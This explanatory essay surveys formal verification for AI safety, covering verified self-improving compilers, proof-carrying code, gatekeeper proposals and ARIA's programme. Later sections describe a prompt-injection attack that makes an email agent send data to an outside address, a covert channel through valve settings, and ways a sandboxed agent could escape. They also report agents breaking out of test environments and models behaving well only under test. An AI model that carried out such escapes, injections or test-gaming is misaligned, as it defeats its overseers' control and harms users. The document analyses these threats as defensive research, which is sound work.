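The transformer also does things that the explanation leaves out. For example, the table that sets how much each number counts is almost, but not exactly, a single simple pattern. Each proof has to assume that the unexplained remainder lowers accuracy as much as possible. In some of the shorter proofs, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for those of the 151 networks that followed the pattern more closely.

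The remainders become a serious problem when there are several in a row. The table is a product of several smaller tables. When the group simplified each one separately, the individual errors were small, but their worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The errors mostly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why. This is the main reason to doubt that the method will work for large models, since this transformer has only one layer and errors could add up across the dozens in a language model. The group suggests settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would no longer be proofs.

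*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two more papers that use the method, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Jaburi and colleagues. It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to test whether researchers have understood a network, because a better explanation leads to a shorter proof or a higher bound. I find this use more promising than certifying large models, since a small network is enough to test an explanation.

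### Why nobody can specify a safe network

The largest of four numbers and the distance between two aircraft have exact definitions, but "a photo of a cat" does not. Specifications for image classifiers therefore start from one photo that a person has labelled, and require the same label for all photos that differ from it only slightly. Such a specification doesn't define what a cat is. A network that answered "cat" to every photo would satisfy it for every photo of a cat, and a proof for a million photos would not cover the next one that someone takes.

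For language, even defining a small change is hard. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns chatbots that must admit to being machines when a user asks. The network to be verified is a tiny classifier that recognizes such questions. To specify its behavior, researchers produced variations of a question, partly with a language model, and used another network to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. They then took the smallest box containing all these lists and required the classifier to recognize every point in it as such a question.

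A proof of this covers infinitely many points, but some of them may belong to a different question or to no sentence at all. A user's phrasing of the question may also fall outside the box. No proof covers the network that turns sentences into numbers or the chatbot that writes the reply.

To prove that a general assistant does no harm, someone would have to define which replies are harmful, and the same reply can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Larger computers and better solvers don't help, because a solver can't start without that definition. Some researchers therefore propose leaving the network itself unproved and verifying a simpler component that checks its actions.

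## Chlipala's proposal for compilers that improve themselves

In a series of essays from 2026, Chlipala proposes compilers as a test case for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor, which designs the next one, and so on. Many AI safety researchers worry that a small flaw in the first system could grow with each round, too fast for people to react. Chlipala chose compilers because nobody can define a safe assistant, while a compiler has a short specification: the output program must behave like the input program.

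Compilers have been used to compile themselves for decades, so this experiment doesn't have to wait for more powerful AI. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala adds that it would pay for itself, because compilers produce the code that runs AI models and faster code needs fewer data centres.

### Proof as a filter for new programs

Chlipala's proposal grew out of CryptOpt, which searches for faster cryptographic code by making random changes. A checker proved correct in Rocq approves the results, so nobody needs to trust the search. In *Formal Verification: The Ultimate Fitness Function*, Chlipala suggests letting a language model propose the changes instead, which he thought nobody had tried. The model could propose anything, because the checker would reject incorrect code.

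He compares this to evolution. Natural selection tests an animal over one life, which can take years and covers only the situations that happen to arise. A proof covers every situation before the program runs. The comparison slightly overstates what proofs can do, since they show whether a program is correct but not which of two correct programs is better. CryptOpt still has to measure speed on a real processor.

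### One theorem for every round

Let S be the source code of a compiler written in the language it compiles. Suppose somebody has proved that S is correct, meaning that for every program, its output behaves like that program. Let C0 be a machine-code version of S. The compiler can now compile itself over and over:

    C1 = the output of C0 on S
    C2 = the output of C1 on S
    C3 = the output of C2 on S

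Every version of the compiler is correct, by induction. C0 behaves like S. If some version Cn behaves like S, then Cn is a correct compiler, so when it compiles S, the output is a next version that also behaves like S. A single proof about S therefore covers any number of rounds.

CompCert can't compile itself because it compiles C but is written in Rocq's language. Chlipala names CakeML as the best-known verified compiler that can.

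But if a compiler always gives the same output for the same input, C1 and C2 are identical, because C0 and C1 compute the same function. The improvement stops after one round. To keep improving, the compiler has to search. Say it has an hour to try variants of a program. C0 tries 1,000 variants of itself and finds one that runs twice as fast. That one can try 2,000 in an hour and may find something better. Chlipala's challenge is to build a compiler that searches this way, using many processors at once. He says earlier verified compilers searched very little and hardly used parallel computing.

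A compiler might also write new source code for its successor, using a different algorithm. The proof about S doesn't cover that code, so each candidate needs a proof of its own:

1. The current compiler proposes a successor, together with a proof that the successor is correct.
2. A proof checker compares the proof with the original specification.
3. If the checker accepts, the successor takes over. Otherwise the current compiler stays in use.

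Small deviations can't build up, because every version must meet the original specification, not just resemble the version before it. Induction is still necessary if the current compiler also compiles the proof checker. If that compiler is correct, the compiled checker behaves as its source code specifies and accepts only valid proofs. The successor is then correct too, so it can safely compile the checker for the next round.

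A compiler that tampered with the checker would be carrying out a version of an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. Thompson changed a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and copied both changes into the new compiler whenever it compiled itself. Once this compiler is installed, an attacker can restore the original source code, and every later version of the compiler will still insert the backdoor even though it appears in no source file. A correct compiler can't do this, because a login program with a backdoor doesn't behave like its source. But the induction starts from the machine code of C0, so a proof about S doesn't protect against the attack if someone builds C0 with an ordinary compiler that contains Thompson's backdoor.

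### What the specification leaves open

The specification does not require a successor to improve on its predecessor. A successor that takes a thousand times as long would satisfy it, and so would one that faithfully compiles a computer virus.

It also leaves the compiler free to choose among correct translations. No one could invent new optimizations without that freedom. Chlipala considers a compiler that runs as a service for many users who keep their code secret. It can translate "x times 2" into either an addition or a shift of the binary digits. It could choose the addition whenever another user's program contains a certain line, and anyone who saw the output would learn something about that program. The service's response time could leak the same information.

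His remedy is to write a menu of acceptable behaviours. Each item is a function that fixes every choice in advance and depends only on information that may become public. The system may pick any item but must then keep to it, so it "gets to surprise us exactly once". For the service, each item would determine a program's translation from that program alone. The constant-time proofs for Bedrock2 work in a similar way, with an unknown function that chooses memory addresses.

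This remedy conflicts with the search that makes the compiler improve. If the search stops after an hour, the best program it has found depends on how busy the machine was, and therefore on other customers. Limiting the number of variants instead of the time would avoid this. The menu also has to cover each new version, because if every successor may pick a new item, the system can surprise people once per round.

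A specification of inputs and outputs also doesn't limit what the compiler does while it runs. A search improves with more processors and memory, so the compiler might take as many as it can reach. Developers can add limits on resources and network access, and Chlipala's challenge asks for proofs of whatever such requirements turn out to matter, but nobody can prove that the list of requirements is complete. *Beliefs about Formal Methods and AI Safety* concludes that verification is one layer of defence among several, because attackers can still use side channels and any mismatch between the specification and the world.

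### Gödel's theorem and the fixed logic

Gödel's theorem, that a consistent logic as strong as Rocq's can't prove its own consistency, looks like a problem for any system that has to approve its successor. Suppose the system and its successor both act only on what they can prove in the same logic. To approve the successor on general grounds, the first system would have to prove that everything this logic proves is true. It can't, because the logic would then prove its own consistency. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb. A reader of Chlipala's essay raised it and proposed starting from weaker logics, devised by Dan Willard, that can prove their own consistency.

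Chlipala replied that people can choose one logic and a method for checking its proofs at the start. Each new compiler then comes with a proof in that logic, "or at least the existence of such a proof is proved". Nobody has to introduce a new logic or show that it is consistent.

This reply works when the compiler comes with an actual proof. The proof is about what a compiler does to programs, not about the logic. People still have to trust the logic, but they do so once and from outside it, as they do for every theorem in Rocq.

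The added clause about existence needs more care, because a proof that a correctness proof exists doesn't establish, inside the logic, that the compiler is correct. By Löb's theorem, the logic can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true" only for statements A that it can prove anyway. The checker would need an extra rule to accept a compiler that comes only with a proof that a correctness proof exists, and the logic's consistency would not be enough to make that rule safe. For example, if a logic L is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it remains consistent after adding the axiom "L is inconsistent". But the enlarged logic proves that every statement has a proof, including the statement that a broken compiler is correct.

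Nobody would add that axiom on purpose, but the example shows that the clause requires people to believe that the logic proves only true statements, at least about which proofs exist. The clause becomes important if the system also improves its proof checker. Suppose it proposes a faster checker and proves that whatever the new one accepts has a proof in the original logic. From then on, each new compiler comes only with a guarantee that a proof exists. Someone who believes that the original logic proves only true statements can accept this for any number of rounds, since every checker refers back to the same logic. So Chlipala's reply still holds, but it requires a stronger assumption than consistency. The system will also have to reject any correct improvement that this logic can't prove correct, though compilers are unlikely to need one.

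Choosing the logic and its checker may be the harder part in practice. People would have to settle on a system before the process starts, and Chlipala says his group is building a replacement for Lean and Rocq. Lean's developers fixed several faults in its proof checker in the summer of 2026, and a program that searches for proofs the checker accepts might find another fault before they do.

### Proof-carrying code for agents that distrust each other

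The scheme so far involves a single system, but in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Chlipala considers many AI agents that sell each other code. The title refers to *The Matrix*, whose hero learns kung fu in moments by downloading it. Agents could acquire skills the same way, but a competitor's code may hide malicious behavior.

A digital signature shows only who sent the code. In one case, a new maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, added an attack that ran only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. The package came from its official source, so checking its origin would not have revealed the attack.

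Proof-carrying code, a term from George Necula's doctoral thesis, lets the recipient check the code itself:

1. The recipient states a rule that outside code must follow.
2. The sender supplies the code and a proof that it follows the rule.
3. The recipient's software works out from the code what the sender has to prove, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that.
4. If it does, the recipient runs the code.

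For example, the recipient might let the code read an array of ten numbers, at positions 0 to 9, and nothing else. The sender offers this line:

    if i < 10 then return a[i]

The sender now has to prove that i lies between 0 and 9 whenever it is less than 10. This is false for i = −1, so no proof exists, and the sender has to add a test that i is at least 0. Finding the proof is the hard part, and it falls to the sender, who knows the code best. If somebody alters the code on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered code still follows the rule.

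The usual alternative is a sandbox, which monitors a program while it runs. Chlipala notes that monitoring slows the program, and that when a sandbox catches a violation, it can often only stop the program.

Compilation complicates the scheme, because recipients usually get machine code and programmers prove things about source code. The sender can use a verified compiler such as CompCert, whose theorem covers all its output. A certifying compiler instead translates the proof along with the program, so the recipient doesn't have to know anything about the compiler.

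How much protection this gives depends on the rule. Early work on proof-carrying code mostly proved that programs access only the memory they have permission to use. Such a proof would not have stopped the event-stream attack, because JavaScript already prevents programs from accessing other memory. To stop it, a rule would have had to limit which data the package could read and where it could send them. For a skill like kung fu, a buyer could probably specify that the new code leaves the rest of the agent alone, but not that it fights well, so the proof would prevent sabotage while the buyer could still get a bad product.

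### Keeping the specification and throwing away the code

If programs can write other programs and prove them correct with little effort, organizations have less reason to keep old code. In *Rewrite All the Code All the Time*, Chlipala predicts that organizations will store specifications and regenerate all their software from them whenever someone discovers a new security risk or a better algorithm.

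In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, he points out that database users already work like this. SQL is the standard language for database queries:

    SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Boston'

The query describes the answer but not how to find it. The database can read the whole table or use an index of cities, and it can return the names in any order. Programmers save the query and let the database make a new plan when the data change.

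Most AI coding tools start from English instead, which Chlipala considers too ambiguous for automatic regeneration. He cites a structured format for requirements, in which a vending machine shall dispense a product when a customer has inserted "payment equal to the cost". If the customer inserts the right coins and then presses the return button, it is unclear whether that still counts as payment. The writer of a logical specification would have to define payment, but could still overlook the customer who pays too much. To catch such gaps, Chlipala recommends imagining that the company's biggest competitor will write the program. The competitor could build a machine that keeps the larger coin and dispenses nothing, while still meeting the specification.

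One reader objected that language models can both write and check programs, and can handle requirements that formal tools can't. Chlipala agreed that this may be good enough where an occasional bug does little harm. Others asked about undocumented features that users rely on, which could vanish when the code is regenerated. He replied that such features are bad to begin with, but conceded that protecting human users from such changes is an open research question. Another reader warned that regenerated code would behave differently in different environments, and that parts that are correct separately may not work together. Chlipala answered that describing the outside systems is perhaps the main difficulty in any specification, and that the best remedy is to extend the proofs to those systems. When asked whether any existing software comes close to his expectations, he said he had not meant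 today's tools.

SQL is good evidence that people will stop caring about generated code if the specification is clear. It is weaker evidence that they need proofs, because they trust database systems that nobody has verified. SQL also covers a narrow task, and even there, experts spend a lot of time adjusting queries that run too slowly. Chlipala has a commercial interest in this subject, since his startup Nectry sells a tool that builds business software from a conversation with a language model.

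### Deep learning and the case for scaling

Chlipala expects machine learning to play "a supporting role, at best" in generating verified compilers. One reason is speed. In *Why "Deep" Often Means "Slow"*, he counts the steps that have to happen one after another. A neural network computes its layers in order. A language model runs the whole network again for each token, and a coding agent calls the model many times in a row. With 100 layers, 1,000 tokens per call and 20 calls, the chain has

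    100 × 1,000 × 20 = 2,000,000 steps.

More processors can serve more users at once, but they can't run these steps in parallel. Known shortcuts, such as using a smaller model to predict several tokens ahead, reduce the number of sequential steps only by a modest factor.

He also argues, in *Deep Learning: The Ultimate Search Engine*, that these models are superb at finding relevant earlier work but much weaker at systematically exploring new ways to combine it.

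One reader asked Chlipala why not wait for the next few generations of models to do this research. He replied that a more structured method, where one exists, should be cheaper and faster, and that speed decides many competitions. He is betting on combinations of logic and neural networks for tasks like proving theorems quickly.

The results of 2026 count against his second criticism. General coding agents proved every lemma in the core of Iris and moved CompCert to Lean, which takes more than looking things up. His point about speed has held up better, since those agents needed about five minutes per lemma, far too long for a compiler meant to test thousands of variants an hour. But taking many steps is a disadvantage only if another method can find the answer in fewer, and Chlipala concedes that logic-based methods have so far given dramatically worse answers on most of the problems people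 care about.

### Making the world easier to reason about

He responds that people should change the problems. Programs once had to extract information from web pages designed for people. Then many sites began to offer interfaces for programs, which no longer had to do the difficult work of interpreting those pages. Similarly, self-driving cars could have their own lanes, more like subway tunnels than ordinary roads, and AI agents could talk to each other in an unambiguous artificial language. His most speculative example is replacing human organs with artificial ones that engineers understand.

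Chlipala expects economic pressure to create bubbles of this kind, and expects them to grow and merge. A reader objected that bubbles take constant upkeep, and that the world is becoming both more standardized and more convoluted. Chlipala replied by asking whether AI systems, as opposed to people, will find the world more surprising. The web example supports him, since site owners gained from the change and could make it alone. Separate lanes, by contrast, need public money and land, and the cars still have to leave them to reach most front doors.

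### From compilers to human values

The hardest objection to the programme is that compilers are too easy a test case, because their specification is obvious and an AI system that deals with people has no comparable specification.

Chlipala's answer builds on the lightbulb, whose single proof removed the definitions between its layers from the trusted base. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, he suggests that proving more of a self-improving AI system might likewise leave fewer specifications to get right, although the top-level one would remain.

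In *AI Alignment at Which Abstraction Level*, Chlipala asks whether that top specification has to mention people at all. He calls humans a complex legacy system, the worst thing to have in a specification. A proof may have to consider how each pair of requirements interacts, and 100 requirements make 4,950 pairs. He is equally wary of telling an AI system to find out what people want and then do it, since the system might manipulate them to learn faster. He would prefer a simpler goal from which good treatment of people follows. Any model of people would then be inside the system, and its accuracy would be part of the proof. He leaves his example of such a goal for the next essay and concedes that people may not be smart enough to find one.

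The comparison with programming languages fails here. The C language can disappear from a theorem about a lamp because C doesn't matter as long as the lamp works, but an AI system's effects on people do matter. If the system's specification never mentions people, someone has to show separately that following it keeps them safe, and no proof assistant can check that argument until someone has defined "safe".

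## Proposals to guarantee the behaviour of whole AI systems

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems that nobody can prove safe. The AI system itself stays unproved, but its outputs take effect only after a separate program has checked them. David Dalrymple and colleagues, who set out the approach in 2024, describe three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
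- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that an output meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

Supporters use "gatekeeper" to mean the program that lets only proved outputs through. CompCert handles register allocation in a similar way, using a verified checker to check the result of an unproved search. But a gatekeeper may have to check decisions about a power grid rather than a graph inside a computer, as CompCert does.

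Dalrymple and colleagues prefer proofs to tests partly because a capable AI system might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts.

### A tank that must not overflow or run dry

Suppose an AI system controls the inflow of a water tank and chooses a new rate every minute, from 0 to 5 centimetres of water per minute. Engineers write this world model:

    level after one minute = level now + inflow − outflow
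    the outflow is between 1 and 3 cm per minute
    the sensor is wrong by at most 1 cm

The specification is that the level always stays between 20 and 80 cm.

Say the sensor reads 74 and the AI proposes an inflow of 5. The real level is between 73 and 75, so after a minute it will be between these values:

    lowest:    73 + 5 − 3 = 75
    highest:   75 + 5 − 1 = 79

Both are within the limits, so the gatekeeper accepts. If the sensor reads 78, the highest possible level is 79 + 5 − 1 = 83, so the gatekeeper refuses. In general, it accepts an inflow if the reading plus the inflow is between 24 and 80.

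When the gatekeeper refuses a proposal, it uses a backup rule that sets the inflow to 3 if the reading is below 50 and to 1 otherwise. With an inflow of 3 the level stays the same or rises by up to 2 cm, and with an inflow of 1 it stays the same or falls by up to 2 cm. A level within the limits therefore stays within them from one minute to the next and, by induction, forever, whatever the AI proposes.

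Only part of this argument is proof:

| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The outflow is between 1 and 3 cm per minute | Modelling, based on measurements and the size of the pipe |
| The sensor is wrong by at most 1 cm | Modelling, based on tests of the sensor |
| The valve delivers the inflow it is set to | Modelling |
| Any level from 20 to 80 cm is safe | A decision by the engineers |
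| If all this is true, the level stays between 20 and 80 cm | Proof |
| The gatekeeper's code applies the check and the backup rule | Proof, by the methods used for the lightbulb |

The model doesn't have to be exact. If the real outflow never goes above 2.6, the theorem still holds, and the gatekeeper is a little more restrictive than necessary. But if the pipe bursts and the outflow rises to 10, the theorem no longer applies. With an inflow of 3, the reading should never fall by more than 2 cm in a minute, so a monitor can detect a faster drop and raise an alarm, but only after the guarantee has been lost.

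A model can also contain probabilities, and the verifier can then prove, for example, that the chance of an overflow is below some limit. Such a proof is only as reliable as the probabilities people put into the model.

The AI could also send a coded message to somebody who watches the valve, because several inflows may be acceptable at any moment and it chooses among them. Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple on the proposal, suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit per question. At one question a minute, that still allows up to 1,440 bits a day, and most control problems don't have a single correct answer.

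### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also started a £59m research programme called Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding body. The original plan, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), was to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow domain, where an AI system would have to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a second, political aim of building agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through gatekeepers.

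The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, £18m for a non-profit organization to develop AI systems that could use these tools, and applications. Nine teams received money for applications in 2025. One project described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) concerns electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that adjust their power use to help balance the grid. Grid operators have avoided the project's AI method because nobody could guarantee that it was safe.

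By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the part about developing AI systems and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He thought he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had counted on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple, now an adviser to the programme, told The Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to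 make AI systems reliable would probably not arrive in time, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He thought the next best thing was to limit the damage.

The programme's aim is now for AI agents to write security software together with machine-checked proofs. Dalrymple's favourite candidate in late 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet instead of dedicated wires. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the budget for this work at £20m. Teams build in eight-week rounds, and an independent team attacks each result. Applications for the current funding round close on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), so much of the work has yet to begin. The programme ends in 2027.

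The programme has so far produced mostly theory and modelling tools. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and proofs. The programme's notebook presents one such language, based on Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places, for instance trucks between a depot and the road. The ARIA version adds randomness, continuously changing quantities, and data attached to the tokens. The notebook's examples are a supply chain for industrial gas, a truck fleet and a chip factory. ARIA also describes alifib, an experimental proof assistant in which programs are diagrams. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

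These may be useful foundations, but ARIA's published accounts describe no AI system that runs a real process under a proved guarantee. The change of plan also moves the programme away from physical systems, where the objections to Guaranteed Safe AI are strongest.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody would soon obtain strong proofs about what AI systems do in the physical world. He was responding to Dalrymple and colleagues and to an earlier paper in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro imagined drones and DNA-synthesis machines that work only with a proof of safety. Omohundro and Ammann replied.

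#### No complete rules for the world

A proof has to start from rules, and Dickson's first premise is that nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical and social world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that the system's design was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land. According to an analysis Dickson cites, programming errors account for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

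Omohundro answered that physicists do have complete rules for everything that happens on Earth at ordinary energies. Those rules are of little practical help, because nobody can calculate from particle physics how an engine will behave, let alone a crowd. He also pointed out that engineers have good simplified models and that millions of bridges stand because of them. A critic replied that the rules for bridges work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that followed every rule. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would not withstand a powerful AI adversary, so he wants proofs that cover every attack open to a defined class of adversaries.

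Such a proof still needs a model, and the choice of model can decide the result. Omohundro gave the example of the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down a bridge in Baltimore. Another critic noted that if the model is a circuit diagram, in which power supplies never fail, it is trivial to prove that the ship keeps its power. Proving this from basic physics is impossible, and no level of detail between the two is obviously correct.

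Ammann replies, more convincingly, that the model only has to allow for everything that can happen, as the range for the tank's outflow does. This answers the objection wherever engineers can find such limits and have good reason to trust them. It doesn't help with the social world, and Ammann herself thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do.

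#### Poor data about the starting point

Even with perfect rules, prediction requires data about the present. Dickson illustrates how far biology is from having such data. A simulation published in 2022 followed one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Omohundro replied that many proofs don't need a simulation, and used a weight on a spring as his example. Without friction, its total energy never changes. If the energy is at most E and the spring has stiffness k, then at every future moment:

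    distance from the resting point  ≤  √(2E / k)

Nobody has to know where the weight is now, and the tank's proof needs only a rough reading. This reply answers the objection for machines with a limit of this kind, but nobody has found such a limit for a human mind or an economy.

Ammann applies the idea to viruses. She says one could show that a virus can't infect people, without simulating a body, by checking that none of its proteins would let it enter a human cell. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, but that error is on the safe side. She concedes that the full scheme is beyond current science. It also covers only viruses that can enter cells by themselves, and not Dickson's earlier example of somebody using a gene-editing tool to insert a dangerous sequence into human cells.

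#### No formal definition of harm

Dickson's third premise is that many of the harms that matter cannot be defined. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so it is unclear whether a rule against misinformation should forbid it.

Omohundro's answer for machines that make DNA is to permit only sequences that a biosafety board has approved with a digital signature. Each machine comes with a proof that it makes nothing else. The proof therefore depends on whether the board signed a sequence, which can be defined exactly, instead of whether the sequence is harmful. I think this is a good reply, although the theorem would still hold if the board approved something dangerous. The approach works because people order DNA one sequence at a time and can wait for approval. It would not work for a chatbot, because nobody could approve every sentence it might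 write.

Another participant in the debate, who favours verified software, explained why harm to others is much harder to rule out than an ordinary bug. A proof can show that a program meets its own specification. To show that none of the program's ordinary requests will ever trigger an unknown fault in a database server somewhere on the internet, a proof would need a description of every system the program might reach.

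#### Two practical objections

Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He accepted that it would get better at proving theorems but expected it to contribute much less to models and specifications. Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and the performance of that year's proof agents largely supports it. But the errors in CLEVER's specifications suggest that Dickson was right to worry about specifications.

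His last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether the machine they are getting is the one the proof describes. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and the buyer of an online service never sees the machine. Omohundro and Ammann propose hardware that identifies itself with cryptographic keys, and Omohundro wants it to delete the keys if anyone tampers with it. That would help, but people would then have to trust the hardware and its maker. Ammann lists the problem among the programme's open questions.

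Together, the replies defend proofs about well-understood machines, but they do not answer Dickson's objections to stronger claims, such as a guarantee that an AI system never lies or never helps anyone build a weapon.

### Proofs as one layer of defence

Omohundro's aim was more modest than some readers had assumed. When a reader asked whether he hoped to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he answered that he wanted to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. That means proofs about ordinary software, such as operating systems, access controls and cryptography, for which good specifications already exist.

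Isolation is the most obvious use. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the UK's AI minister mentions an OpenAI agent that accessed information on an Australian government website without authorization.

Suppose an agent runs in its own compartment on a kernel like seL4, with one permitted channel to a file server. seL4's isolation theorems cover every program that could run in the compartment, so it makes no difference how clever the agent is. They still leave it several ways to cause harm:

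| What the agent might do | Does the isolation proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Use a bug in the kernel to change another program's memory | Yes, on hardware that the proof covers |
| Use an internet connection that somebody allowed by mistake | No, because the proof assumes that the written policy is the intended one |
| Attack the file server through the permitted channel | No, unless the server has its own proof |
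| Work out a secret from how long other programs take | No, because the theorems leave out timing |
| Deliver code with a hidden flaw, or persuade someone to let it out | No |

Access rules and cryptography can close some of these gaps. For example, a payment system could carry out an agent's orders only if they are signed with a key the agent can't reach. Developers could prove that the system ignores unsigned orders, much as Erbsen and colleagues did for the garage-door opener. But the agent might still persuade the key's owner to sign.

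Ammann argues that this kind of work favours defenders. An AI system that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to the people who fix them, while a proof permanently removes a whole class of bugs. Attackers would then turn to the unproved parts, as the bugs found around verified systems show, but those parts would be smaller.

Some critics of Guaranteed Safe AI also welcome more secure software, but object that securing software isn't really a plan for making AI safe. The objection is fair, since a well-isolated system can still give terrible advice. But a developer who can't stop a model from escaping, or a foreign government from stealing it, will have trouble enforcing any other safety measure.

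### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, but the agent can still do damage with the tools it needs and is allowed to use, such as programs that send email or delete files. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer proposes that an agent write out its whole plan and that a checker compare the plan with formal rules before any of it runs. This resembles proof-carrying code, with the agent as the untrusted sender.

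His main example is an agent that summarizes a user's email. In one of the messages, an attacker tells the agent to send the summary to an outside address and not to mention doing so. An agent that decides on each step as it goes may read this message and obey. If the agent has to finish its plan before it opens the mailbox, the attacker's instruction can't add a step.

An attacker can also hide the instruction in the description of a tool, which the agent reads while planning. The plan might then look like this:

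    emails  = fetch_email
    summary = summarize emails
    send_email (to: outside address, body: summary)
    return summary

To catch this, the company writes a rule:

    nothing that comes from fetch_email may end up in the body of send_email
    if the recipient is outside the company

The checker follows the data through the plan. The emails go into the summary, the summary goes into the body, and the recipient is outside the company, so the checker rejects the plan before the agent opens any messages.

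Rules can also describe what a plan must achieve, and here the usual trouble with specifications returns. Suppose a user wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent plans to delete every file whose name ends in `.txt`, because that takes only one step. The plan meets this specification:

    afterwards, foo.txt and bar.txt do not exist

The specification also has to require that all other files are still there. The delete tool needs a similar statement about the files it leaves alone, or the checker couldn't verify even a correct plan.

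Meijer claims that checking plans in advance makes violations impossible, but this holds only for the rules that somebody wrote, and only if the checker and the tool descriptions are right. The rule about email wouldn't stop an agent from putting the summary into a calendar invitation to an outsider. If the plan looks up the recipient's address while it runs, the checker can't determine in advance whether the address belongs to the company, so the system must check it then. Meijer accepts that plans will need such checks.

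The step that summarizes the emails is also a weak point. The language model that writes the summary still reads the attacker's message, which may cause it to write a false one. Meijer falls back on conventional filters to address this.

Fixing the plan in advance also makes an agent less flexible. It can summarize a mailbox this way, but the right plan for a request such as "deal with whatever is urgent" depends on what the messages contain. The agent would have to read them before writing a second plan, which the attacker's text could then influence, although the rule about outside recipients would still apply. Meijer reports no experiments on how many attacks his method stops, and says nobody has formally measured how it affects an agent's usefulness.
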